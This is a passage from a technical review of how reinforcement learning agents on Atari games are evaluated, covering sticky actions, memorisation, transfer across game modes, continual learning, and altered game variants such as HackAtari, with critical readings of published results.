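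4. The next episode follows the path with the highest total found so far.

In a deterministic game, the update in step 3 is

$$\hat q(h,a) = r + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

where $r$ is the reward that followed action $a$ at history $h$, and $h'$ is the history that resulted. Untried actions have a value of $-\infty$. The Brute can always collect at least $\hat q(h,a)$ points by repeating the same moves, so it only has to try an action once to know where it leads.

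Suppose the Brute's best game of Space Invaders so far scored 300 points. In a later episode it repeats those moves until it takes a different action at random, and it finishes with 340. The backward pass now gives the random action a higher value than the one it replaced, so the next episode repeats the new sequence and scores 340 again.

Random actions become rarer at histories the Brute has visited often, which keeps it close to one promising path. Machado and colleagues argue that this works because single actions have little effect in most Atari games. (Their paper gives two formulas for the rate of random actions. After 100 visits, one gives about 1% and the other about 0.1%, so anyone rebuilding the Brute should try both.)

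To run the Brute with sticky actions, Machado and colleagues made it count how often each outcome followed each action and use the averages, but this doesn't help much. Whenever a delayed action changes the screen, the game moves to a different branch of the tree, and the chance of returning to any particular history shrinks exponentially with its length. Two identical screens also count as different histories if the Brute reached them by different routes. The Brute therefore runs out of stored experience early in each episode and starts choosing actions at random.

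### The five-game comparison

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two ordinary learning methods on five games, with and without sticky actions. One was DQN. The other, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, uses a linear formula to score hand-designed features of the screen, such as the distances between coloured blobs. Each method trained for 50 million frames, and its score is the average of its last 100 training episodes. The table shows the score without noise, followed by the score with a stickiness of 0.25:

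| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while DQN never lost more than 11%. Machado and colleagues conclude that the noise substantially affected only the Brute. This slightly understates the effect on Sarsa(λ), which lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. With 24 training runs per setting, neither drop is likely to be due to chance. Sarsa(λ) may have relied partly on determinism, or the noise may have made those games harder, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

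Each method learned from scratch under the same noise used to score it. The Brute's 308 points in Asterix therefore measure what it can learn when no routine repeats exactly, rather than how its 6,909-point routine performs when the controls become unreliable. The experiment shows whether a learning method depends on determinism, but not how a finished policy would perform in a changed game.

An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone did change the conditions after training. They used HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks over many generations, to produce one version in deterministic games and another in games with some randomness. They then scored both on 61 games with increasing amounts of three kinds of noise: idle steps at the start, random actions, and repeats of the previous action. The version from deterministic games did significantly worse under even mild noise, so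 neural networks can also come to depend on determinism. The version evolved with randomness scored lower in deterministic games but held up better under noise.

### Agents that memorise levels despite the noise

An agent can respond to every screen and still have memorised its training levels. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested whether sticky actions prevent or reveal such memorisation. Their agents moved around small mazes seen from above. Each maze contained two objects worth 1 point each, two worth −1 each, and a key that was worth 0.1 and ended the episode, so a perfect score was 2.1. An agent that hadn't found the key after 200 steps lost a point. The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and were tested on separate ones.

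One experiment flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability 0.5. The flips stayed the same whenever an agent returned to a maze, but they followed no pattern across mazes. An agent could therefore score well only by recognising each maze and remembering which objects were good there. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes of the simplest type, an open room, scored an average of 2.0 on those mazes and −0.1 on new ones.

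Training with sticky actions at a stickiness of 0.25 did not prevent this. Agents in the open rooms still learned even the random rewards almost perfectly. Starting each episode from a random position had about the same effect. Combining the two made it harder for agents to memorise large numbers of mazes with obstacles, but they still overfitted seriously in the mazes with tunnels.

Sticky actions did no better at revealing poor generalisation. Zhang and colleagues trained agents without noise, then tested them on the same mazes with sticky actions turned on. Agents that did badly on new mazes kept their high scores in this test.

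With sticky actions on, an agent trained on only 10 tunnel mazes sometimes went a step off course in a familiar maze, but it corrected itself and collected almost the full 2.1 points. When it started the same maze from a different position, it spent all 200 steps stuck in a corner. Zhang and colleagues describe what it had learned as a "soft" lookup table, because it still works after small disturbances. The agent sampled its actions from its policy's probabilities, so it had probably already taken most of these small detours in training.

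A second agent, trained on 10,000 mazes, handled the new starting positions easily. In one episode with sticky actions, however, a late move pushed it into a bad object and it finished with about 1.1 points. In those two episodes, the agent that had memorised its mazes outscored the one that had learned to navigate. Zhang and colleagues picked these episodes by hand, and averaging over many episodes would remove the effect of bad luck. Even on average, though, agents trained on 10 mazes and on 10,000 scored almost the same under sticky actions.

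In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a weaker form of noise than the ALE's. Their environment repeats the action the agent *chose* on the previous step, whereas the ALE repeats the action it *executed*. An agent that switches to a new action and keeps choosing it therefore waits at most one step for it to take effect. At a stickiness of 0.99, the noise becomes an almost constant one-step delay. This hardly matters in a maze where nothing else moves, and the agent trained on 10 mazes could still collect all the points. When Zhang and colleagues tried the ALE's rule at 0.99, every agent failed because the environment kept repeating the initial "stay" action. Failures were just as common among agents that generalised well, so the stronger noise was no better at finding the ones that had memorised.

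Random starting positions put an agent in less familiar situations, but they can also fail to reveal memorisation. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards learned to navigate from any position, but it also remembered what each object was worth in each maze. Only testing it on new mazes could show that this knowledge was useless elsewhere.

### Why noise can still improve generalisation

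*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about noise. It trained agents on 500 levels of CoinRun, where the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and added randomness in two ways. In some runs, the environment occasionally replaced the agent's action with a random one. In others, agents received a larger entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions instead of settling on one. Both changes raised scores on new levels by similar amounts.

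The paper reports that adding randomness helped more than four standard methods of reducing overfitting: penalising large weights (L2 regularisation), switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout), covering parts of the picture with coloured rectangles, and normalising the network's internal signals (batch normalisation). That ranking is less certain than the basic result, because the agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps and those with a weight penalty trained for 256 million. Combining the added randomness with the other methods brought little further improvement.

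The CoinRun and maze results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues also found that noise during training raised test scores a little but didn't stop agents from memorising. When they assigned rewards at random, no training method could have done well on new mazes, because there was no general rule to learn. CoinRun has general rules, such as jumping before an obstacle. Random actions make the agent reach the same obstacle from slightly different positions and at different speeds, which probably makes a general rule more useful than a memory of exact screens.

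The kind of noise also matters, because a random action can put the agent somewhere it would never have chosen to go, while a repeated action usually makes it turn or stop a little late. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* didn't test sticky actions, so its results don't show that sticky actions would help as much as random ones in CoinRun.

Training with noise can make an agent generalise better, but a high score on the training levels, even with noise, doesn't show that it has. Evaluators still need to test the agent on new levels.

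### Whether sticky actions make games harder

In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of sticky actions on many more games. They trained an agent called MEME separately on each of 57 Atari games, with and without sticky actions. In the comparison below, a human-normalised score of 0% means random play and 100% means the human baseline.

| MEME's result | Without sticky actions | With sticky actions |
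|---|---|---|
| Frames needed to beat the human baseline in all 57 games | 390 million | 505 million |
| Games above the baseline after 200 million frames | 54 | 54 |
| Mean human-normalised score after 1 billion frames | 4,087% | 3,463% |
| Median human-normalised score after 1 billion frames | 1,185% | 1,074% |

With sticky actions, MEME still beat the human baseline in all 57 games, though it needed about 30% more frames to do so and its mean score fell by 15%. It could not have beaten the baseline in every game by replaying fixed sequences of actions.

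Kapturowski and colleagues attribute MEME's lower scores with sticky actions to incorrect action labels. Part of MEME learns to predict which action the agent took from the change on the screen, and uses what it learns to encourage exploration. With sticky actions, the agent may record "left" when the game executed "right", so this part of MEME learns from some wrong examples. Kapturowski and colleagues expect that scores would drop much less if sticky actions were implemented in a way that kept the labels correct, but they didn't test this.

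If they are right, the noise hurts an agent that never relied on determinism, which Machado and colleagues did not intend. But wrong labels may not explain the whole drop. MEME repeats each action for four frames, and the ALE's noise blocks a new action for all four only 0.4% of the time, so most labels would still be correct for at least part of the step. Some of the lost points may come from moving late in games that need precise timing. Training MEME with the executed action as the label could separate the two explanations. If its scores recovered fully, the wrong labels would explain the whole drop.

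### Longer delays with a real joystick

Sticky actions cause much shorter delays than those in a physical system. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays Atari games by moving a real joystick while a camera films the screen. They measured a delay of roughly 165 milliseconds between a signal appearing on the screen and the joystick registering the right action, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action.

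The robot's delay of 165 milliseconds is about 10 frames at 60 frames a second. With a stickiness of 0.25, a new action is late by a third of a frame on average, so the robot's delay is about 30 times as long. The chance that sticky actions delay a new action by 10 frames or more is $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. The robot's delay is also fairly steady, so an agent can learn to act early, while a sticky-action delay is unpredictable. A good score with sticky actions is therefore weak evidence that a policy could cope with a slow robot.

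Agents can learn despite the longer delay. Javed and colleagues trained an agent from scratch on the robot for five and a half hours per game, and it improved at all six games. Besides the camera picture, the network received a summary of its recent actions, which helps when the latest commands haven't yet had a visible effect.

The policies were still sensitive to small differences in the hardware. After the policies had trained for six hours on one robot, Javed and colleagues tested them on a second robot built to the same design but with a different joystick. The policies did worse in all six games, especially where timing mattered. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle towards the ball but kept missing by a small margin. In two of the games, Javed and colleagues let the agent continue learning on the second robot, and it improved.

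These agents had learned from a camera and a moving joystick, so they could not have relied on exact repetition, but they had still adapted to the timing of one machine. Sticky actions with the same setting in training and test would not reveal this dependence. An evaluator who wants to detect it should change the timing between training and test, for example with a longer fixed delay.

### How recent Atari papers use sticky actions

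Many Atari papers from 2025 and 2026 use sticky actions, but not all do. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the usually recommended stickiness of 0.25 in both training and evaluation. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which adds tree search to a standard training method, uses sticky actions on 57 games. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not use them.

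Two papers that report a stickiness of 0.25 may still test agents on different tasks. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) uses that value but applies frame skip twice, so each action lasts 16 frames instead of 4. The paper discloses this and uses the same setting for all its Atari runs. Its agents choose fewer than four actions a second, and stickiness delays a new action by an average of about 2% of the time between decisions, compared with 8% under the usual frame skip. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those from standard sticky-action experiments.

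Stickiness can even vary within a paper. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a stickiness of 0 for one set of Pong runs and 0.25 for others, and it tests Freeway with and without sticky actions. It describes the opponent in the noise-free Pong runs as reactive. But a reactive opponent doesn't make a deterministic game random, so a memorised sequence of actions would still work.

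## Training on one game mode and testing on another

Sticky actions test an agent on the game it trained on, while a different game mode tests it on a closely related game that the cartridge's makers had already designed.

### Where the modes come from

The Atari 2600 console had switches for choosing a game's mode, which is a variant of the game, and its difficulty. Machado and colleagues added both settings to the ALE, leaving out modes that need two players. Of the 60 games on their list, 12 have only one combination of mode and difficulty, or flavour. The other 48 have 414 flavours between them, an average of 8.6 each, though Asteroids has 66 and more than half of the 48 have four or fewer.

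The designers of these variants made them to entertain people, with no learning algorithm in mind. Researchers who build their own test can choose changes that suit their method, even without meaning to. Lintunen and Machado (2026) still cite the designers' independence as an advantage of Atari games. That advantage is limited, because researchers still choose which games and flavours to use. Farebrother and colleagues picked 13 flavours from four games. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, avoided part of that choice by using all 72 flavours of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway.

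### The first experiments

Farebrother and colleagues trained on the default flavour of each game, m0d0, and tested on nine others:

- **Freeway:** m1d0 is the mode with buses and heavier, faster traffic, and m1d1 adds the harsher penalty for collisions. In m4d0, the vehicles look the same as in the default game, but some of them speed up and slow down.
- **Hero:** the player searches a maze of caves for a trapped miner. The default game starts at level 1, m1d0 at level 5 and m2d0 at level 10.
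- **Breakout:** m12d0 is the mode with hidden bricks.
- **Space Invaders:** the player shoots at rows of aliens from behind three shields. In m1d0 the shields move from side to side. In m1d1 the player's cannon is also wider, which makes it easier to hit. In m9d0 the aliens are invisible until a shot hits one.

(Their list of flavours likens Freeway's mode 4 to mode 1. Their main text likens it to the default game, and the design that Rusu and colleagues set out agrees with the main text.)

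The protocol has four steps:

1. Train DQN on the default flavour for 50 million frames, with a stickiness of 0.25.
2. Stop learning and play 100 episodes in each of the other flavours, still choosing 1% of actions at random.
3. Repeat the whole procedure five times and average the scores.
4. For comparison, train new agents from scratch in each test flavour, also for 50 million frames.

The table below gives the results. It also includes scores for agents trained on the default flavour with regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) and the score from repeating the single best action.

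| Test flavour | Trained on default | Trained on default, regularised | Best single action | Trained from scratch there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 7.5 | 29.9 |
| Hero m1d0 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 75.8 | 1,425.2 |
| Hero m2d0 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 326.1 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 43.4 | 31.0 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
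| Space Invaders m1d0 | 258.9 | 456.0 | 192.6 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 140.4 | 146.0 | 180.9 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 179.0 | 290.0 | 174.6 | 518.0 |

DQN transferred poorly, even between flavours that a person would find very similar. In Freeway m4d0, where only the cars' speed had changed, it made about half as many crossings as an agent trained on that flavour. In Space Invaders m1d0, where the shields move, it scored about a third as much as an agent trained on that flavour.

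In Hero, the agents usually reached level 3 of the default game, and sometimes level 4, but scored almost nothing when they started at level 5. Farebrother and colleagues note that level 5 introduces few new mechanics, and suggest that the agents had memorised their routes. With sticky actions, the agents could not have relied on a fixed list of moves, so anything they memorised was probably more like the soft lookup tables that Zhang and colleagues found. Level 5 is also harder to learn. Agents trained there from scratch scored 1,425 points, compared with 9,034 for agents trained and tested on the default game.

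Farebrother and colleagues also saved a copy of each agent every 500,000 frames and tested it on the other flavours. In Freeway m4d0, the score rose and then levelled off. In m1d0 and m1d1, it rose and then fell, while the agent kept improving on the default flavour. They interpreted this as overfitting to that flavour. The other games did not show such a clear rise and fall.

Testing only the final policy would miss this pattern, so testing copies saved earlier in training is also worthwhile. An evaluator who uses the test scores to pick the best copy needs another flavour for the final test, because the first one has already influenced the choice.

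### What regularisation changed

The regularised agents used both dropout and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The penalty was $10^{-4}$ times the sum of the squared weights. Dropout switched off 5% of the units in the image-processing layers and 10% in the layer after them.

In Freeway m4d0, regularisation raised the test score from 15.8 to 20.6 but lowered the score on the default game from 31.4 to 25.9. The generalisation gap therefore shrank from 15.6 to 5.3, but about half of that reduction came from the lower default score. In Breakout the gap fell from 29.1 to 3.1 even though the agents became worse at both flavours, so a smaller gap alone does not show that regularisation helped.

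The Freeway improvements may also be slightly overstated. Farebrother and colleagues tuned their settings on Freeway by balancing the score on the default flavour against zero-shot scores, which their appendix reports for m1d0 and m4d0. The test flavours therefore probably influenced the choice of settings. In the other three games, which they did not use for tuning, regularisation raised the average score in four of six flavours, but the runs varied a lot.

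### Comparing a policy with one repeated action

In Freeway m1d0, a flavour neither policy had trained on, the regularised policy made 5.8 crossings, 29 times as many as the ordinary policy's 0.2.

Repeating the best single action scored 5.0 crossings. In Freeway that action is almost certainly "up", because a chicken that keeps walking gets hit and falls back a lane but still reaches the other side about five times before time runs out. The regularised policy averaged 0.8 crossings more. Its standard deviation across the five runs was 3.5, so the standard error of its average is $3.5/\sqrt{5}$, or about 1.6 crossings, which is twice the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the regularised policy plays better than an agent that repeats one action regardless of what is on the screen.

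The result in m1d1 is similar, with 4.4 crossings against 4.2. Regularisation may have taught the agents something general about avoiding traffic, or it may only have made them move up more often. Farebrother and colleagues noticed that with too much dropout, scores stopped improving in both training and testing, and suggested that the network was favouring certain actions whatever the state.

A habit of going up might also explain the rise and fall during training. An agent that has just learned to go up would do fairly well in heavy traffic. Later it learns to time its crossings to the default traffic, and when the cars are faster, that timing could work less well than simply going up. Counting how often each saved copy chose "up" would test this explanation.

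The evidence for better generalisation is stronger in Freeway m4d0, where the regularised policy made 20.6 crossings and the best single action made 7.5. Across the nine flavours, the ordinary policy clearly beat the best single action only in Freeway m4d0 and Breakout. With regularisation, the policy probably also beat it in Space Invaders m1d0. In Space Invaders m1d1, both policies scored below the best single action.

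This baseline needs no training. The evaluator plays some episodes with each of the 18 actions, picks the action with the best score, and tests it on new episodes. A random policy gives a second reference score.

### Why training from scratch is not an upper limit

Farebrother and colleagues say the score of agents trained from scratch in a flavour is, in theory, an upper bound on what DQN can achieve there. That would be true if training always found the best policy it could, but it often doesn't.

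In Freeway m1d0, agents trained from scratch averaged 4.8 crossings, slightly fewer than the best single action achieved. Their standard deviation was 9.3, which fits one run that learned to cross more than 20 times and four that hardly scored. Rewards are rare in heavy traffic, so an agent that starts with random moves may never learn that crossing the road earns a reward. The regularised policy outscored agents trained from scratch in two Freeway flavours, m1d0 and m1d1, but in both flavours most of the agents trained from scratch had learned almost nothing.

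Longer training raises the reference score, which is the score of an agent trained from scratch on the test flavour. Rusu and colleagues trained Rainbow-IQN, a stronger descendant of DQN, for 200 million frames. In Freeway m1d0, it made 25.8 crossings when trained there from scratch and 0.4 when trained on the default flavour. DQN had also failed to transfer, but its low score from scratch made the failure look small.

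Training an agent in the test mode for 200 million frames does not guarantee a good reference score. In Timed Breakout, the player has to clear one wall as fast as possible, and the screen shows the time instead of the score. The ball and bat behave exactly as in the default game. Agents trained on the default game scored 117 points in Timed Breakout, while agents trained from scratch in that mode scored 82 after 10 million frames and 72 after 200 million.

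### Separating a harder mode from a failure to transfer

A score can drop in a new flavour because the flavour is harder, or because the agent can't apply what it has learned. Let $J_0$ be the agent's return on the default flavour, $J_z$ its zero-shot return on the new one, and $J_s$ the return of an agent trained from scratch on the new one. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$J_0 - J_z = (J_0 - J_s) + (J_s - J_z)$$

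The first part estimates how much harder the new flavour is for this kind of agent. The second estimates what the agent loses by having trained elsewhere. Two changes to Space Invaders, with scores from Rusu and colleagues, show how different the split can be:

| | Invisible aliens | Wider cannon |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on default ($J_0$) | 2,168 | 2,168 |
| Trained from scratch on the new flavour ($J_s$) | 838 | 1,939 |
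| Trained on default, tested on the new flavour ($J_z$) | 278 | 106 |
| Drop from a harder flavour | 1,330 | 229 |
| Drop from failed transfer | 560 | 1,833 |

The total drops are similar, at about 1,900 and 2,100 points. With invisible aliens, 70% of the drop comes from the game being harder. A person would hardly notice the wider cannon, but with it, 89% of the drop comes from the agent failing to transfer what it learned.

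The split is only as reliable as the scores of the agents trained from scratch. In Timed Breakout, the second part of the split is negative. Rusu and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each flavour and reported the best three agents from each search, so their from-scratch scores are somewhat optimistic.

The split also assumes that a point is worth the same in both flavours, which is not always true. Timed Breakout has one wall to clear, while the default game has two. Rusu and colleagues therefore report the transferred score as a percentage of the score from scratch, $100 \times J_z/J_s$, which can be compared across games with different scoring. It is 33% for the invisible aliens and 5% for the wider cannon. But the percentage exceeds 100% whenever the transferred policy outscores the one trained from scratch, and it is meaningless when agents trained from scratch score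 close to zero, as DQN did in Freeway m1d1.

### When several things change at once

Some flavours change more than they seem to. Space Invaders m9d0 makes the aliens invisible, but Rusu and colleagues identify mode 8 as the one that makes no other change, so mode 9 must also change something else. Mode 8 is therefore the better choice for measuring the effect of invisible aliens.

The designers' changes can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on which others come with it. Rusu and colleagues found such interactions in all three games using an analysis of variance, a standard statistical test of how much each change, and each combination of changes, contributes to the differences between scores.

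In Freeway, agents trained on the default flavour made 33.1 crossings whether the difficulty switch was on or off. When the cars' speeds varied, the same agents made 18.3 crossings with the switch off and 13.2 with it on, so the switch lowered scores only in combination with varying speeds. Agents trained in those two varying-speed flavours made about 33 crossings in each, so neither was much harder to learn. The switch only makes collisions more costly, which probably matters little to an agent that is rarely hit. Varying speeds cause more collisions, which makes the penalty matter more.

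Researchers can average scores over a large random sample of generated levels, but there are too few flavours to do the same with them. Running more episodes makes the score on one flavour more precise, but doesn't show how the agent would do on other changes to the game. Researchers who need more variants can create them by editing a game's memory, as in *HackAtari* (2024).

Results from a few flavours can also differ between agents. The two studies got similar results in Freeway m4d0, where the transferred policy reached 53% of the score of one trained from scratch for DQN and 55% for Rainbow-IQN. With Breakout's invisible bricks, DQN reached 64% and Rainbow-IQN only 9%, although Rainbow-IQN was far better at the default game. Rainbow-IQN's longer training may have fitted it more closely to visible bricks, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

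The choice of training flavour matters too. When Rusu and colleagues tested agents trained on each flavour of a game on all its other flavours, the default was often not the best one to train on. Training on the default is a sensible convention because it prevents researchers from choosing a favourable starting point, but poor transfer from the default doesn't mean that every flavour would transfer poorly.

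### Letting the agent keep learning

Fine-tuning measures how much training on one flavour helps the agent learn another. Unlike in a zero-shot test, the agent continues to learn in the new flavour, starting with the network it trained on the old one.

Farebrother and colleagues fine-tuned their DQN agents for another 50 million frames. Some of the results were:

| Test flavour | Fine-tuned | Regularised, then fine-tuned | From scratch, 50 million frames | From scratch, 100 million frames |
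|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Hero m1d0 | 496.7 | 4,104.6 | 1,425.2 | 5,026.8 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 67.6 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 926.1 | 1,033.5 | 753.6 | 979.7 |

The comparison with agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames is stricter than the one with agents trained for 50 million, because it counts the frames the fine-tuned agent spent on the default game. Agents fine-tuned from a regularised network beat those trained from scratch for 50 million frames in eight of the nine flavours, and those trained for 100 million in six. Fine-tuning saves more frames as the number of flavours grows, since the agent trains on the default game only once. Preparing for $n$ new flavours takes $50 + 50n$ million frames with fine-tuning, and $100n$ million if each agent trains from scratch for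 100 million.

Farebrother and colleagues conclude that regularisation helps the network learn more general features, which later training can adapt. The Hero result supports this, since the regularised network led to a score eight times as high as the ordinary network did. Freeway m1d0 is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, an ordinary network trained on the default game may help there just by making the agent go up, so that it finds rewards sooner.

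In another experiment, they kept only the regularised network's image-processing layers and reset the rest to random values. After 50 million frames in Freeway m1d0, these agents made 0.7 crossings, compared with 25.4 when the whole network was kept. This also suggests that the benefit did not come mainly from general visual features, since keeping the image layers should then have preserved more of it. In Hero m2d0, however, keeping only those layers worked better than keeping the whole network, with 455 points against 211.

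Fine-tuning can succeed where zero-shot transfer fails. With the wider cannon in Space Invaders, Rainbow-IQN's zero-shot score was 5% of the score it reached when fully trained from scratch in that flavour. After 10 million frames of fine-tuning, a twentieth of the usual training, it reached 77%, compared with 16% for an agent trained from scratch for the same number of frames. The agent had learned a lot that was useful in the new flavour, but its policy needed adjustment to use it. The zero-shot score is the better test of whether an agent can cope with a change it meets without warning, while the fine-tuned score is more relevant if the agent will have time to practise.

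### Game modes in continual learning

Recent work mostly uses Atari modes to study continual learning, in which an agent learns tasks one after another. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on ten modes of Space Invaders and seven of Freeway, with one million steps on each. It reports the average success rate, where 1 means the agent solves every mode. Agents that started each mode from scratch reached 0.56 in Space Invaders and 0.19 in Freeway. Agents that fine-tuned the network from the previous mode, and saved a copy after each mode, reached 0.99 and 0.81.

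Without the saved copies, the same method scored only 0.44 and 0.15, because training on later modes overwrote what the network had learned about earlier ones. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on the same series of modes in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, with ten training runs per method.

Both papers also measure forward transfer, which compares how quickly an agent learns with and without earlier training:

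$$FT = \frac{AUC - AUC_b}{1 - AUC_b}$$

Here $AUC$ is the agent's average success rate over all of its training on a mode, and $AUC_b$ is the same average for an agent that starts from scratch. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.2, forward transfer is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, so earlier training produced half of the possible improvement. In the first of these papers, fine-tuning had a forward transfer of 0.73 in Space Invaders and 0.64 in Freeway. These scores don't measure how well the agent played when it first encountered a mode, because the averages cover a million steps of training.

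In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the same two games, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that fine-tuning works when tasks are similar but can slow learning when they are not. They define the distance between two tasks by the difference between their best policies, or between the values of actions under those policies. By the policy measure, two flavours that look quite different are still close if the same policy is best in both.

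The best policy for a new mode is unknown in advance, so their method uses a short zero-shot trial to choose how much of the earlier training to keep. Three networks play the new mode: the one from the previous task, one that combines knowledge from all earlier tasks, and an untrained one. Learning then starts from whichever scores best. However, a network can do badly in such a trial and still be the best place to start, as happened with the wider cannon in Space Invaders.

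## Testing on simplified or altered games

An agent's score may drop in a new game mode because the mode is harder. Training another agent there from scratch can test this, but only if that agent learns the mode well. Blüml and colleagues instead propose changing the game in ways that don't lower people's scores, which they call simplifications. They argue that if people find the altered game no harder, an agent that suddenly fails at it must have relied on something other than the skill the game seems to require. Built-in modes often make a game harder, so this kind of test needs new variants.

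### Editing the console's memory

An early way to get such variants was to rewrite the games. *ToyBox* (2018) and its successor *Toybox* (2019) present new versions of Atari games whose state a researcher can edit at any moment. One test checks whether an agent has learned to avoid the enemies in the maze game Amidar. If the enemies follow a fixed list of positions, moving one has no effect because it jumps to the next position on the list, so the test needs enemies that move by a rule. *Toybox* also tracks where the agent goes, since the score alone does not fully describe its behaviour.

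HackAtari, the software that Blüml and colleagues use, alters the original games instead. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites parts of the console's 128 bytes of memory while a game runs. Earlier projects had worked out what many of the bytes store. In Freeway, for example, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black.

Some edits have no effect. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in bytes 21 and 50, but the game rewrites byte 50 at every step, so only a change to byte 21 moves the paddle. *HackAtari* describes how to make the opponent stand still after it hits the ball:

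1. At each step, compare the ball's position with its previous position to see which way it is moving.
2. If it is moving towards the agent, reset the opponent's paddle to the height at which it last hit the ball.
3. When the agent returns the ball, stop overwriting the height, so that the opponent can move again.

The ball and the agent's paddle work as before. If anything the game should be easier, because the opponent starts moving later.

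Another variant stops all the cars in Freeway, so the chicken only has to walk across the road. In Space Invaders, HackAtari can shift the shields one or three pixels to the right, a change people often don't notice. The suite grew from 50 variants of 16 games in 2024 to more than 224 variants of 33 games in 2025.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Pong variant tests for a shortcut that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered using agents called SCoBots (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). A SCoBot makes decisions in steps that a person can read. It receives a list of the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) then learns to imitate the network.

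In Pong, the tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, and the correlation between their heights is above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal.

Agents that learned from the picture had the same weakness. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both kinds of agent dropped to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a network's decision, had not revealed this because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that plays properly.

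SCoBots that received no information about the opponent could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, so an agent can play well without watching the opponent.

### How agents and people did

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variants of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames, with a stickiness of 0.25. Each type of agent played 30 episodes of every original game and variant, ten with each of three random seeds.

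For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and used one variant for each of 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variant for 15. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers kept 128, excluding those who had stopped playing properly or had technical problems.

The table gives some of the scores, first on the original game and then on the variant. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used training method that improves the policy in small steps, and IMPALA is designed for training on many machines at once.

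| Variant | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Breakout, red bat and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing, red player | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
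| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People did better on 13 of the 15 variants. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the edit adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Most agents lost most of their score on most variants.

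IMPALA handled the variants best among the agents that learn from pictures. It lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, but it had started so far ahead of professional games testers that its average over all the variants was still above their level. In Breakout, for example, it lost three quarters of its points, but its remaining 76 were still more than twice the professional score of 30.5.

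Nobody has established why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its method of collecting data and its smoother policy updates helped. Its larger network may also have helped, but their paper is inconsistent about whether PPO used a similar one. PPO used the standard smaller network according to the main text, but an IMPALA-style one according to the appendix.

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%. Colour changes largely didn't affect SCoBots and other object-based agents, which is unsurprising because they receive only the type and position of each object. Most gameplay changes caused large drops even for these agents.

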